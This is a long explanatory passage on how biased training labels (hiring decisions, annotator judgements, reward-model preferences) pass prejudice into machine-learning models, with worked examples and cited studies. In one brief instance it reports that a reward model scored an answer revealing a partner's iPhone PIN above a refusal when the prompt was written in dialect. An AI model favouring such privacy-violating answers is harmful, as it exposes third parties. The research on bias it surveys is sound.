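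They then trained scoring models on the lowered scores and compared each model's top 100 applicants with the top 100 on the original, fair scores. With the biographies intact, the models picked 90–98% of the men in the fair top 100 but only 35–47% of the women. With explicit signs of gender removed, they picked 78–86% of the men and 61–71% of the women, so the gap was much smaller but remained. The applicants were synthetic, and real résumés contain a wider range of clues to gender.

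Leaving a feature out can even make a model better at predicting the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a condition for this. Let $Y$ be the target, $Z$ the feature in question, $X$ all the other features, and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ the expected value of the biased label given all of them. If

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X) \leq 0$$

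then a model without $Z$ predicts the target at least as well. In words, $Z$ should go if, among people who are otherwise alike, it doesn't move the predictions in the same direction as the truth. The word "women's" meets this condition in the committee example, since it lowers the predictions and has nothing to do with merit. Deleting it makes the model worse at predicting what the committee did and better at predicting who is qualified.

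Their main example is about crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer and is therefore less likely to offend again. But the same policing makes another arrest more likely. A model trained on arrests would raise this person's risk score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower the score.

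Something similar could happen with promotions. If prejudiced managers promoted a woman as often as a male colleague, she has probably done better work than he has. A model trained on correct labels could use her sex to give her credit for this, and removing that information would make the model less fair. But a model trained on the managers' other decisions would use her sex to mark her down.

The effect of deleting a protected attribute is therefore hard to predict. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports results from four policy settings. Deletion narrowed the gaps somewhat in models for education crowdfunding and student outcomes. It had no effect in a model for housing safety, and it made a model for inmates' mental health slightly less fair.

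### How a cut-off can magnify prejudice

A score affects someone only when the company uses it to make a decision. Suppose the model in the committee example can recognize skill and sex, and gives qualified men a 100% chance of acceptance and qualified women a 60% chance. If the company accepts everyone above 50%, it takes all the qualified women, including the 40 whom the committee turned away. If it has 500 posts and fills them from the top of the ranking, it takes 500 men and no women, though the committee accepted 60 women. The same model, trained on the same labels, can therefore remove the committee's prejudice from the decisions or exclude women entirely, depending on the cut-off.

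Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when a model trained on such labels will reject an entire group. They start from the best rule that the available features allow, which sorts each group into promising and unpromising applicants. The rule is wrong about a share $n$ of people in both groups. This is ordinary noise, and it affects men and women equally. Then the prejudice comes in: with probability $v$, the people doing the labelling give a deserving member of the disadvantaged group a negative label. The share of promising women with a positive label is then

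$$(1-n)(1-v)$$

A model that makes as few errors as possible predicts the most common label among people with the same inputs. If fewer than half of the promising women in the biased data were accepted, the model makes the fewest errors on that data by rejecting all promising women. It also rejects the unpromising ones, so it rejects every woman.

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 women are promising under the rule, and let $n$ be 0.1 and $v$ be 0.45. Of the promising women, 900 deserve to be accepted, and the committee accepts 55% of those, or 495. The other 505 promising women have negative labels. A model that accepts all 1,000 contradicts 505 labels, while one that rejects them all contradicts only 495, so training favours rejecting them. The model therefore rejects every deserving woman, although the committee rejected only 45% of them. If the committee had rejected 44%, then 504 of the promising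 women would have had positive labels, and the model would have accepted all 1,000.

The tipping point depends on the noise. Setting the share equal to one half gives $v = 1 - \frac{1}{2(1-n)}$.

| Ordinary noise ($n$) | Share of deserving women the committee can reject before the model rejects all women |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 17% |

Noise alone does not harm men, because most promising men still have positive labels as long as $n$ is below one half. But the larger $n$ is, the less prejudice it takes to give most promising women negative labels. This is worrying for hiring, because a résumé is a fairly poor guide to how well someone will do a job, so $n$ is probably large.

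Real models are unlikely to change so abruptly. Blum and Stangl assume that all promising women have the same chance of a positive label, but real applicants differ, so the strongest women might stay above the cut-off while others fell below it. A model also can't reject promising women as a group unless it has data on gender or can infer it. Otherwise, it treats promising women and men as one group. When men are the large majority, most of that group has positive labels, so the model accepts everyone in it.

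There is still some evidence of the effect in real data. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped the labels of four in five high-earning women in the Adult data, the equal-opportunity gap was 0.52, almost as large as the 0.55 they got by flipping all of them. The model treated high-earning women almost as if none had correct labels, even though a fifth still did.

A model can also magnify an imbalance more mildly, without making a group disappear. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained models to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the models tended to be at recognizing its women compared with its men. Suppose 30% of surgeons are women, and a recruiter's program recognizes 80% of the male surgeons but only 60% of the female ones. Women then make up about 24% of the surgeons it finds, so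 a recruiter who relies on it starts with a more unequal list than the profession itself.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Blum and Stangl's result assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of examples can't be the cause of the bias. A larger dataset only makes the estimate of the 49.5% more exact. With 1,000 promising women, there is a 36% chance that more than half of them get positive labels by luck, in which case the model accepts them all. With 100,000, the chance is less than one in a thousand, so in this example collecting more data makes the model less likely to be fair.

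Different data could help, such as labels from people without the prejudice or records of how people later did in the job. Blum and Stangl also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a suitable fairness requirement recovers the right rule from the biased labels.

Collecting more labels from whichever group seems worse off isn't a safe alternative, because biased labels can make the wrong group look disadvantaged, as they did in the census experiment by Li and colleagues.

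### When a model's decisions become the next labels

A company that uses a model also keeps a record of the model's decisions, and may later train a new model on them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies this process in models trained on internet data that comes to include their own output. Google researchers had already begun to watermark their machine translation system's output because they worried that the system would learn from it.

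Their simplest example is a set of photographs of female health workers who, from the pictures alone, could be either doctors or nurses. Two-thirds of the pictures are labeled "nurse". A program that always chooses the more likely label will label every new picture "nurse", and when people post these labels online, the next training set contains an even larger majority of nurses. A program that instead labels a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" keeps the proportion the same but gets more pictures wrong. A developer who cares only about accuracy would therefore choose the first program, which never labels anyone a doctor.

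Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far this can go. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and each model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its own training data. Then, however many rounds follow, the model's bias differs from that of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ if people label half of the new examples and $10\delta$ if they label one in ten. In the paper's experiments, a simple image classifier stayed stable, while a program that labelled who was doing what in photographs became markedly more gender-biased. The limit applies only to the bias that feedback adds, so any prejudice in the human labels remains. The limit is also of little use when $\delta$ is large, as it is for a model that turns a 45% rejection rate into 100%.

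Such a loop can continue even after the prejudice that started it is gone. Suppose the company in the committee example replaces the committee that rejected 45% of deserving women with one that has no prejudice. The new committee decides half of next year's applications and the model decides the rest. Another 1,000 promising women apply. The committee considers 500 and accepts the 450 who deserve it, while the model rejects the other 500. The file now covers 2,000 promising women, of whom 945 (47%) have positive labels. Because this is less than half, a model retrained on the whole file again rejects all promising women. Each further year adds 450 positive labels per 1,000 promising women, so the share falls towards 45% and the rejections continue. If the company had kept the model's decisions out of the file, the share would have risen to 63% within a year, and the next model would have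 accepted the promising women.

Some employers' files contain labels only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. These are called selective labels. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a case at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023 a program has also recommended candidates to them. The portal trained it on replies from people whom recruiters had contacted, so the training data included no reply from a woman whom recruiters had overlooked, however suitable she was. The program's lists were less fair with respect to gender than the lists recruiters made by searching themselves. This result is consistent with a feedback loop, but the study didn't test whether the labels were the cause.

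A system can also drive people away. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a loop in which a group with a low selection rate applies less often and may eventually disappear from the pool. Non-native speakers may likewise give up on a speech recognition product that misunderstands them, so it learns only from native speakers. Taori and Hashimoto's limit doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the mix of people or pictures stays the same. The damage would be hard to see in the company's figures, because if only the strongest women still apply, their selection rate may look normal.

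Developers can deliberately create a feedback loop when they use a language model to write extra training examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested this over several rounds, each time mixing 3,600 unbiased real examples with biased synthetic ones. The model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women with each round. Adding fresh unbiased data each round did not stop the bias from growing.

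Hiring had feedback loops even before companies used software, because the people they hired went on to judge later applicants. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a company whose view of each group depends on whom it has already hired. It proves that the company can come close to the best possible result simply by hiring from each group in turn until it has enough information to tell which is better, even if it doesn't know how strong its bias is. But the model lets every past hire influence the next decision, as if the hiring committee never stopped growing. It also assumes that the groups really differ in average quality, which is problematic when the groups are men and women.

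## Do hired annotators pass on their prejudices too?

An employer's files record decisions that managers made for their own purposes, often years before anyone thought of training a model on them. Many tasks, such as identifying offensive tweets or choosing the better of two chatbot answers, have no such records, so developers pay people to judge thousands of examples. These annotators, or raters, follow written instructions and often know nothing about who wrote what they read. Several of them judge each item, and the developer typically settles disagreements by majority vote.

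A developer who pays for labels can rewrite the instructions, hire different raters and measure how often they disagree. Taking the majority label from several raters removes much of the random error. If each of three raters independently makes a mistake on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But voting doesn't remove an error that most raters share. If 70% of the available raters misread a harmless phrase as an insult, the majority of three raters chosen at random will call it an insult 78% of the time.

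### Tweets in African American English

The best-known example of a shared error comes from programs that detect abuse online. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 with at least three raters per tweet and the other of about 100,000 with five. They used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

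The correlations alone don't show that the labels were wrong. The people who assembled the smaller collection had searched for terms from a database of hate speech, and annotators labeled 77% of the tweets they found "offensive". Such a search could bring in a different mix of tweets from each dialect.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it flagged tweets that the raters had not.

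| Training data | False label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These figures leave out any harmless tweet that the raters had also flagged, because the classifier's output then matched the label. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Since it still wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect, the raters must have called at least 87% of the dialect's test tweets offensive or hateful. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for Black users.

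To find out whether raters were misjudging the dialect, the researchers collected five new labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group of raters saw only the text. The researchers told a second group which dialect the tweet was probably in and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. Raters in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Asking raters to consider race also made them less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally (18.0%, down from 26.9%), but telling them the probable dialect had no significant effect on their answers to that question.

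Adding a line of context therefore removed more than a fifth of the "yes" answers about possible offence. This takes much less work than correcting the labels statistically afterwards. But three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily right. The right answer is clearer in other cases. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company that also learned from paid raters, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

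### Which raters make these judgements

Raters might flag the dialect because they dislike Black people or because they don't know what the words mean. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post had six raters of varied race and politics.

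The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found posts that were hostile to Black people, with a correlation of −0.57. Higher scorers also tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Squaring the correlations shows that these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the hostile posts and less than 1% for the dialect posts. White and Black raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. In the second study, where some posts also contained swearing or slurs, conservatives rated the dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

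So prejudice seems to explain why raters miss racism much better than why they flag the dialect. Hiring more Black raters might not reduce the false flags much, but telling raters about the dialect did reduce them in an experiment. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with their raters' judgements. The scores correlated more closely with the ratings of raters who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of raters who scored low (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

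### From raters' choices to a chatbot's answers

Chatbot developers often ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If the answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual model is

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is logistic regression again, with the rater's choice as the label. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal result as

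$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets how much the scores count, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ times the gap between two scores is 0.7, training doubles the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other. A modest preference among a few hundred raters can therefore affect the answers every user gets.

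In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. After the rewrite, all 17 models picked the better answer less often. The drop averaged four percentage points and was significant for 12 of the models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

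All 17 models also scored answers in standard English above the rewritten ones, even when the prompt was in the dialect. Clumsy rewriting may explain some of this gap, since speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one set of the rewriting rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is decisive. It's also unclear whether chatbots should reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

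More recent work hasn't found a uniform penalty either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, always with the same correct answer. Eight of the models gave the two versions different average scores, but the differences were small, and for every model the dialect that scored higher depended on the topic. Across the models, problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while problems about logic and planning scored higher in African American English.

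Tests that change the prompt and keep the answer fixed can also detect differences that, in theory, don't affect the chatbot. If a reward model adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, $Z_x$ cancels it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model gave identical answers a higher score under a "male" prompt than a "female" one in 73.8% of comparisons, and under a "white" prompt than a "Black" one in 69.0%. The average gap was about 0.24 points in both cases, and any part of it that is the same for every answer would cancel.

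Answers scored higher under the prompt for which a chatbot had written them, by about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race. This bonus would not cancel, and it would push a chatbot to answer the groups differently. The full gap would matter if somebody used the scores to compare people, for example by ranking job applicants.

Comparing two answers to one prompt avoids this problem. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did this in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), using pairs of sentences, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. Five leading models scored the stereotype higher in 52% to 67% of pairs. For race, seven of the 16 favoured stereotypes, while the seven that ranked highest on a standard benchmark favoured the opposite.

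Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data counteract racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and occupation. That is plausible, but the results for gender were less consistent in a second test that only swapped pronouns. Six models leaned male, four leaned female and six leaned neither way.

Reward models for image generators can also be biased. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that training image generators to raise these models' scores disproportionately sexualized female subjects and made the people in the pictures less diverse.

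### Raters or the underlying model?

Raters may not be the only source of these biases, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues trained reward models in the same way on the same comparisons, but started from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The versions based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Among existing reward models from a single developer, those based on Llama had scored "Freedom" highest as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, while those based on Gemma had scored "Love" highest. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow the difference substantially, and even then a similar gap involving a third language model remained.

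A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence about the people who labelled its data. Better evidence comes from changing the raters and keeping everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings improved toxicity scores by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Emotional awareness improved by 5.0 points more with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and by 4.7 points more with white raters' than with Black raters'.

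These differences are modest, but they show that raters' views reach the finished model. They don't prove that any group was prejudiced, since men may have been too tolerant of toxic answers or women too strict.

### How a majority erases a minority

Suppose a fifth of the available raters recognize a post as hateful, perhaps because it uses a coded insult aimed at people like them, and the rest think it is harmless. The developer picks raters at random.

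| Votes per post | Chance that the label is "hateful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |

Paying for more votes is a standard way to improve labels, but it makes the minority's judgement rarer in the training data. Reward models have a similar problem without a formal vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice of fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, the model scores A higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone.

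Whose judgements are outvoted depends on who the annotators are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. But in the data that *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) analyses, the majority label was closest to the judgements of women, white people, graduates and Generation Z, who were the largest groups among the raters. The paper proposes adding rules learned from outvoted groups to a model of the majority. These rules can only make a model flag more content, so they could catch hateful posts that the majority missed, but they couldn't stop a classifier from flagging harmless tweets in African American English.

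### Modelling each rater separately

A developer can also keep every rater's labels and train a model to predict how each rater would label a post. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with 27,665 social media posts, each checked for hate speech by at least three of 18 raters. The model has one shared part that turns text into numbers and a separate final layer, or "head", for each rater, which learns only from that rater's labels. To get a single answer, the developer takes a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

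This model matched the raters' majority labels better than one trained directly on those labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 compared with 57.3. Davani and colleagues suggest that voting makes labels inconsistent. Two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them, even if each rater was consistent. Training this model took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the one trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes, and they got a lower score, 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts.

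The results were less clear for a set of Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions. Separate heads did better on two emotions and worse on four. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, separate heads did better on four emotions, though most differences were within the variation between runs. Heads for individual raters therefore need many labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree, which gives each part of the model more labels to learn from.

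The more reliable benefit was predicting when human raters would disagree. When the heads gave different answers, the raters had usually disagreed too, and differences between the heads predicted this better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. A platform could use these differences to send disputed posts to a human moderator.

However, predicting the majority label more accurately doesn't give the minority any more influence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three models, including one with a separate head for each rater, on posts from another hate speech collection. Where raters had disagreed, about 70% of the predictions matched the majority and only 30% matched anyone in the minority. The model with separate heads averaged their outputs, so the majority still outweighed the minority in the final prediction. The paper describes "jury learning" as a stronger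 alternative because it lets a developer decide how much weight each group of raters gets.

Ali and colleagues found a larger benefit from keeping disagreement when they trained language models to be less toxic. Using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. But each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all also gave the models more labels to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

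### When no single label is correct

Calling a label prejudiced assumes there was a right answer. Label bias is a gap between a label and its target, but people may disagree about the target. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports agreement of 0.27 for the emotion labels and 0.46 for the hate speech collection, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such differences in preference data reflect a real diversity of values, and that developers are wrong to discard them as errors.

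This argument is convincing for some disagreements. Two people who both understand a joke about religion can still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it, and more information may not settle the matter. In other cases, the question is too vague. In the 2019 experiment, raters who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. Both answers can be correct, so a developer who wants a label for "offensive" has to specify who might take offence.

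The case for preserving disagreement is less convincing when raters disagree about what the words mean. Someone who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and a model that treats this reading as a perspective preserves the mistake. Other ratings may express no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often have no real preference between the answers they compare, and that developers should check for this before they model individual raters' values.

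Even when a disagreement is about values, keeping every rater's vote doesn't settle what a system should do. A model with a head for each rater also reproduces the judgements of raters who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts. A platform still has to remove such a post or leave it up, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Using a majority vote is also a choice about whose judgement counts, because it gives the most influence to whichever group has the most raters.

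## Can a model trained on biased decisions be fairer than the people who made them?

A model that learns to predict managers' decisions copies the prejudice in them. A company can instead train a model on what happened after the decisions, such as how well the people it hired did their jobs. The economists Rambachan and Roth showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) that prejudice can then have the opposite effect, which they call bias reversal. The higher the standard managers set for a group, the more the model favours that group.

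### How prejudice can reverse

Suppose applicants' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women. The managers judge ability accurately but hire men above 50 and women only above 60. The men they hire average 75 and the women average 80. If performance at work matches ability, a model trained on employees' performance learns that women do better, so it scores a woman above a man with the same résumé.

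Women are no more able than men in this example. The managers rejected women who scored between 50 and 60 but hired men who did. If they had set the minimum score for women at 90, the women they hired would average 95, and the model would favour women even more.

Whether this happens depends on the label. The table gives the predictions of a model whose only feature is sex.

| Label | People in the training data | Prediction for a man | Prediction for a woman |
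|---|---|---|---|
| The managers' decision | All applicants | 50% chance of a job | 40% chance of a job |
| Performance | Employees only | 75 | 80 |
| Performance, with 0 for everyone rejected | All applicants | 37.5 | 32 |

In the last row, half of the men average 75 and the rest count as 0, which gives an average of 37.5. For women, 40% average 80 and the rest count as 0, which gives 32. Rambachan and Roth prove that the pattern is general. As the managers' prejudice grows, predictions for the disfavoured group rise or stay the same with the second label, and fall or stay the same with the other two.

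The model trained on performance is biased in the opposite direction from the managers, because it would rank women above equally able men. Its predictions are also far too high for applicants as a whole, who average 50. If the managers had instead favoured women by setting a hiring threshold of 40 for them, the women they hired would average 70, and the model would rank women below equally able men.

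Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on New York City's stop-and-frisk records, which cover over 4 million pedestrian stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. In these records, prejudice creates more data about Black people, because prejudiced officers search them on weaker grounds. Those officers find contraband on a smaller share of the Black people they search, so a model trained on the results learns that Black people are less likely to carry it. The researchers removed some searches from the data to simulate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whom officers would search placed more of them there. This confirms that the mechanism works in realistic data, but because the prejudice was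 simulated, it doesn't show how any model that police actually use treats Black people.

### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires managers to know something that the data don't contain. If the company's files included an accurate test of ability, the model could give sex no weight, because women who scored 70 would have performed as well as men who scored 70. Bias reversal also requires the model's inputs to include each applicant's sex or information that reveals it. Rambachan and Roth show that the effect can go in either direction if the inputs reveal sex only partly.

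The managers' prejudice must also lead them to hold women to a higher standard. The committee instead rejected 40% of qualified women regardless of how good they were. The women it accepted would therefore perform as well as the men, and a model trained on their performance would favour neither sex.

The most doubtful assumption is that the company measures performance without prejudice. The women in the example average only 5 points more than the men, so if supervisors rate women 6 points lower than they deserve, the averages become 75 for men and 74 for women, and the model favours men. Raising the hiring bar for women by two points raises their average by only one, so prejudice in ratings needs to be only half as large as prejudice in hiring to cancel the women's lead. In many companies the same managers hire and rate people, so this seems likely to happen often. Objective measures such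 as sales figures would be safer labels, but many jobs have none.

### Why missing outcomes make models hard to train and test

Performance records are selective labels, because a company can't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. Courts use risk-assessment programs to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial, but a defendant in jail has little opportunity to do either.

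This makes training hard because some kinds of people may be entirely missing from the data. The company in the example has never employed a woman with an ability between 50 and 60, so it has no evidence of how such women perform. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. A common correction gives more weight to selected people who resemble the rejected ones, but this doesn't help if the company never selected anyone like them.

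Testing a new model is hard for the same reason. Suppose it recommends 100 past applicants, of whom the managers hired 30 and rejected 70. If 24 of the 30 did well, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on how the other 70 would have done. A developer who reports the 80% success rate among the 30 as the model's success rate is assuming that the managers had no good reason to reject the others.

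*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still obtains only partial answers when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. An exact answer requires assuming that selected and rejected people with the same records are alike on average, and that people with any record had some chance of being selected. The second assumption fails for the women between 50 and 60.

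### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City judges, used differences between judges to reduce this problem. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. They could then take the people released by lenient judges, whose outcomes they knew, and let the model choose which of them to detain until its detention rate matched a stricter judge's. If the people it left free caused fewer problems than those the stricter judge released, the model had chosen better.

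One of their simulations suggested that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Missing court is a better label than an arrest because it depends less on how heavily police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood.

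These are large gains, but no court tried the model in this study. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates, such as keeping a parent with a child, and a model that predicts only one outcome would not account for them.

### An experiment with résumé screening

The most direct way to find out how rejected applicants would have done is to give some of them a chance. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which a large company did this when hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications. It labeled applicants who received a job offer as successes and everyone else as failures, including people its screeners had never interviewed. These labels resemble those in the last row of the table, so we might expect the algorithm to copy the screeners' prejudices.

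The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of the 800 and left the others to its human screeners. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment. The screeners chose about half of the algorithm's candidates when there was no guarantee, and the guarantee led the company to interview an additional 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected.

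These additional candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. By Cowgill's estimate, they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners had picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by lines of code added or deleted per day, which is crude, although colleagues reviewed the code and the company didn't reward people for its length.

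Cowgill writes that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges, and that these candidates accounted for the gains. But in the 2020 draft, the sections on differences between candidates and the role of inconsistent screening have headings and no content. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the algorithm found good engineers than that it treated women more fairly.

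### How inconsistent people can produce a fairer model

Suppose ten managers each score a random tenth of the applicants. Four of them mark women down by 10 points, two mark women up by 10, and four treat men and women equally. A model trained on all the scores learns the average, a penalty of 2 points for women. Every woman gets that penalty, but none risks losing 10 points by being assigned to one of the four harshest managers. Averaging reduces bias only where the managers differ. If all ten mark women down by 10 points, the model learns the full 10-point penalty.

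Cowgill describes a second way inconsistency can help. Recruiters who usually prefer one kind of candidate will sometimes pick another, perhaps because their mood has changed or a different recruiter is on duty. Each exception works like a small experiment that shows how the candidates they usually pass over perform.

In a simple version of his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a woman who would pass the interview 80% of the time and a man who would pass 40% of the time. The company records a success only if the recruiter picks a candidate and the candidate passes. If the recruiter picks the woman with probability $q$, her recorded success rate is $0.8q$ and the man's is $0.4(1-q)$. A model trained on these records always chooses whoever has the higher rate.

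| How often the recruiter picks the woman | Her recorded success rate | His recorded success rate | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 40% | Always the man |
| 20% of the time | 16% | 32% | Always the man |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 24% | Always the woman |

At 40%, the model overcomes the recruiter's prejudice. At 20%, it makes things worse, because the recruiter at least gave the woman one chance in five. The tipping point is at one-third, and in general it is

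$$q = \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the neglected candidate's chance of passing and $p_0$ is the favoured candidate's. If the two are equally good, the tipping point is one-half, so any preference for the man is enough for the model to choose him every time. The mechanism can help women who are much better than the men recruiters prefer, but not women who are just as good.

Part of the problem is that the company counts candidates as failures if it never interviewed them. If it trained the model only on candidates it had interviewed, the woman's success rate would be 80% no matter how rarely recruiters picked her. The recruiters' inconsistency would still matter, because without it the training data would include no women.

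Inconsistent recruiters can't make up for prejudiced interviewers. If interviewers fail half of the women who deserve to pass, the woman's chance of passing falls from 80% to 40%, the same as the man's. Nothing in the data would then lead the model to rank her above him, even if recruiters choose between the two by tossing a coin.

Real decisions are often inconsistent enough to make these effects plausible. Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, writes with a co-author that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, warns that experts' decisions could be better but less useful as training data, because experts may be more consistent than other people. Researchers can also use differences between decision-makers to estimate the missing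 outcomes, although *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as "overly strong".

### Trying under-represented candidates on purpose

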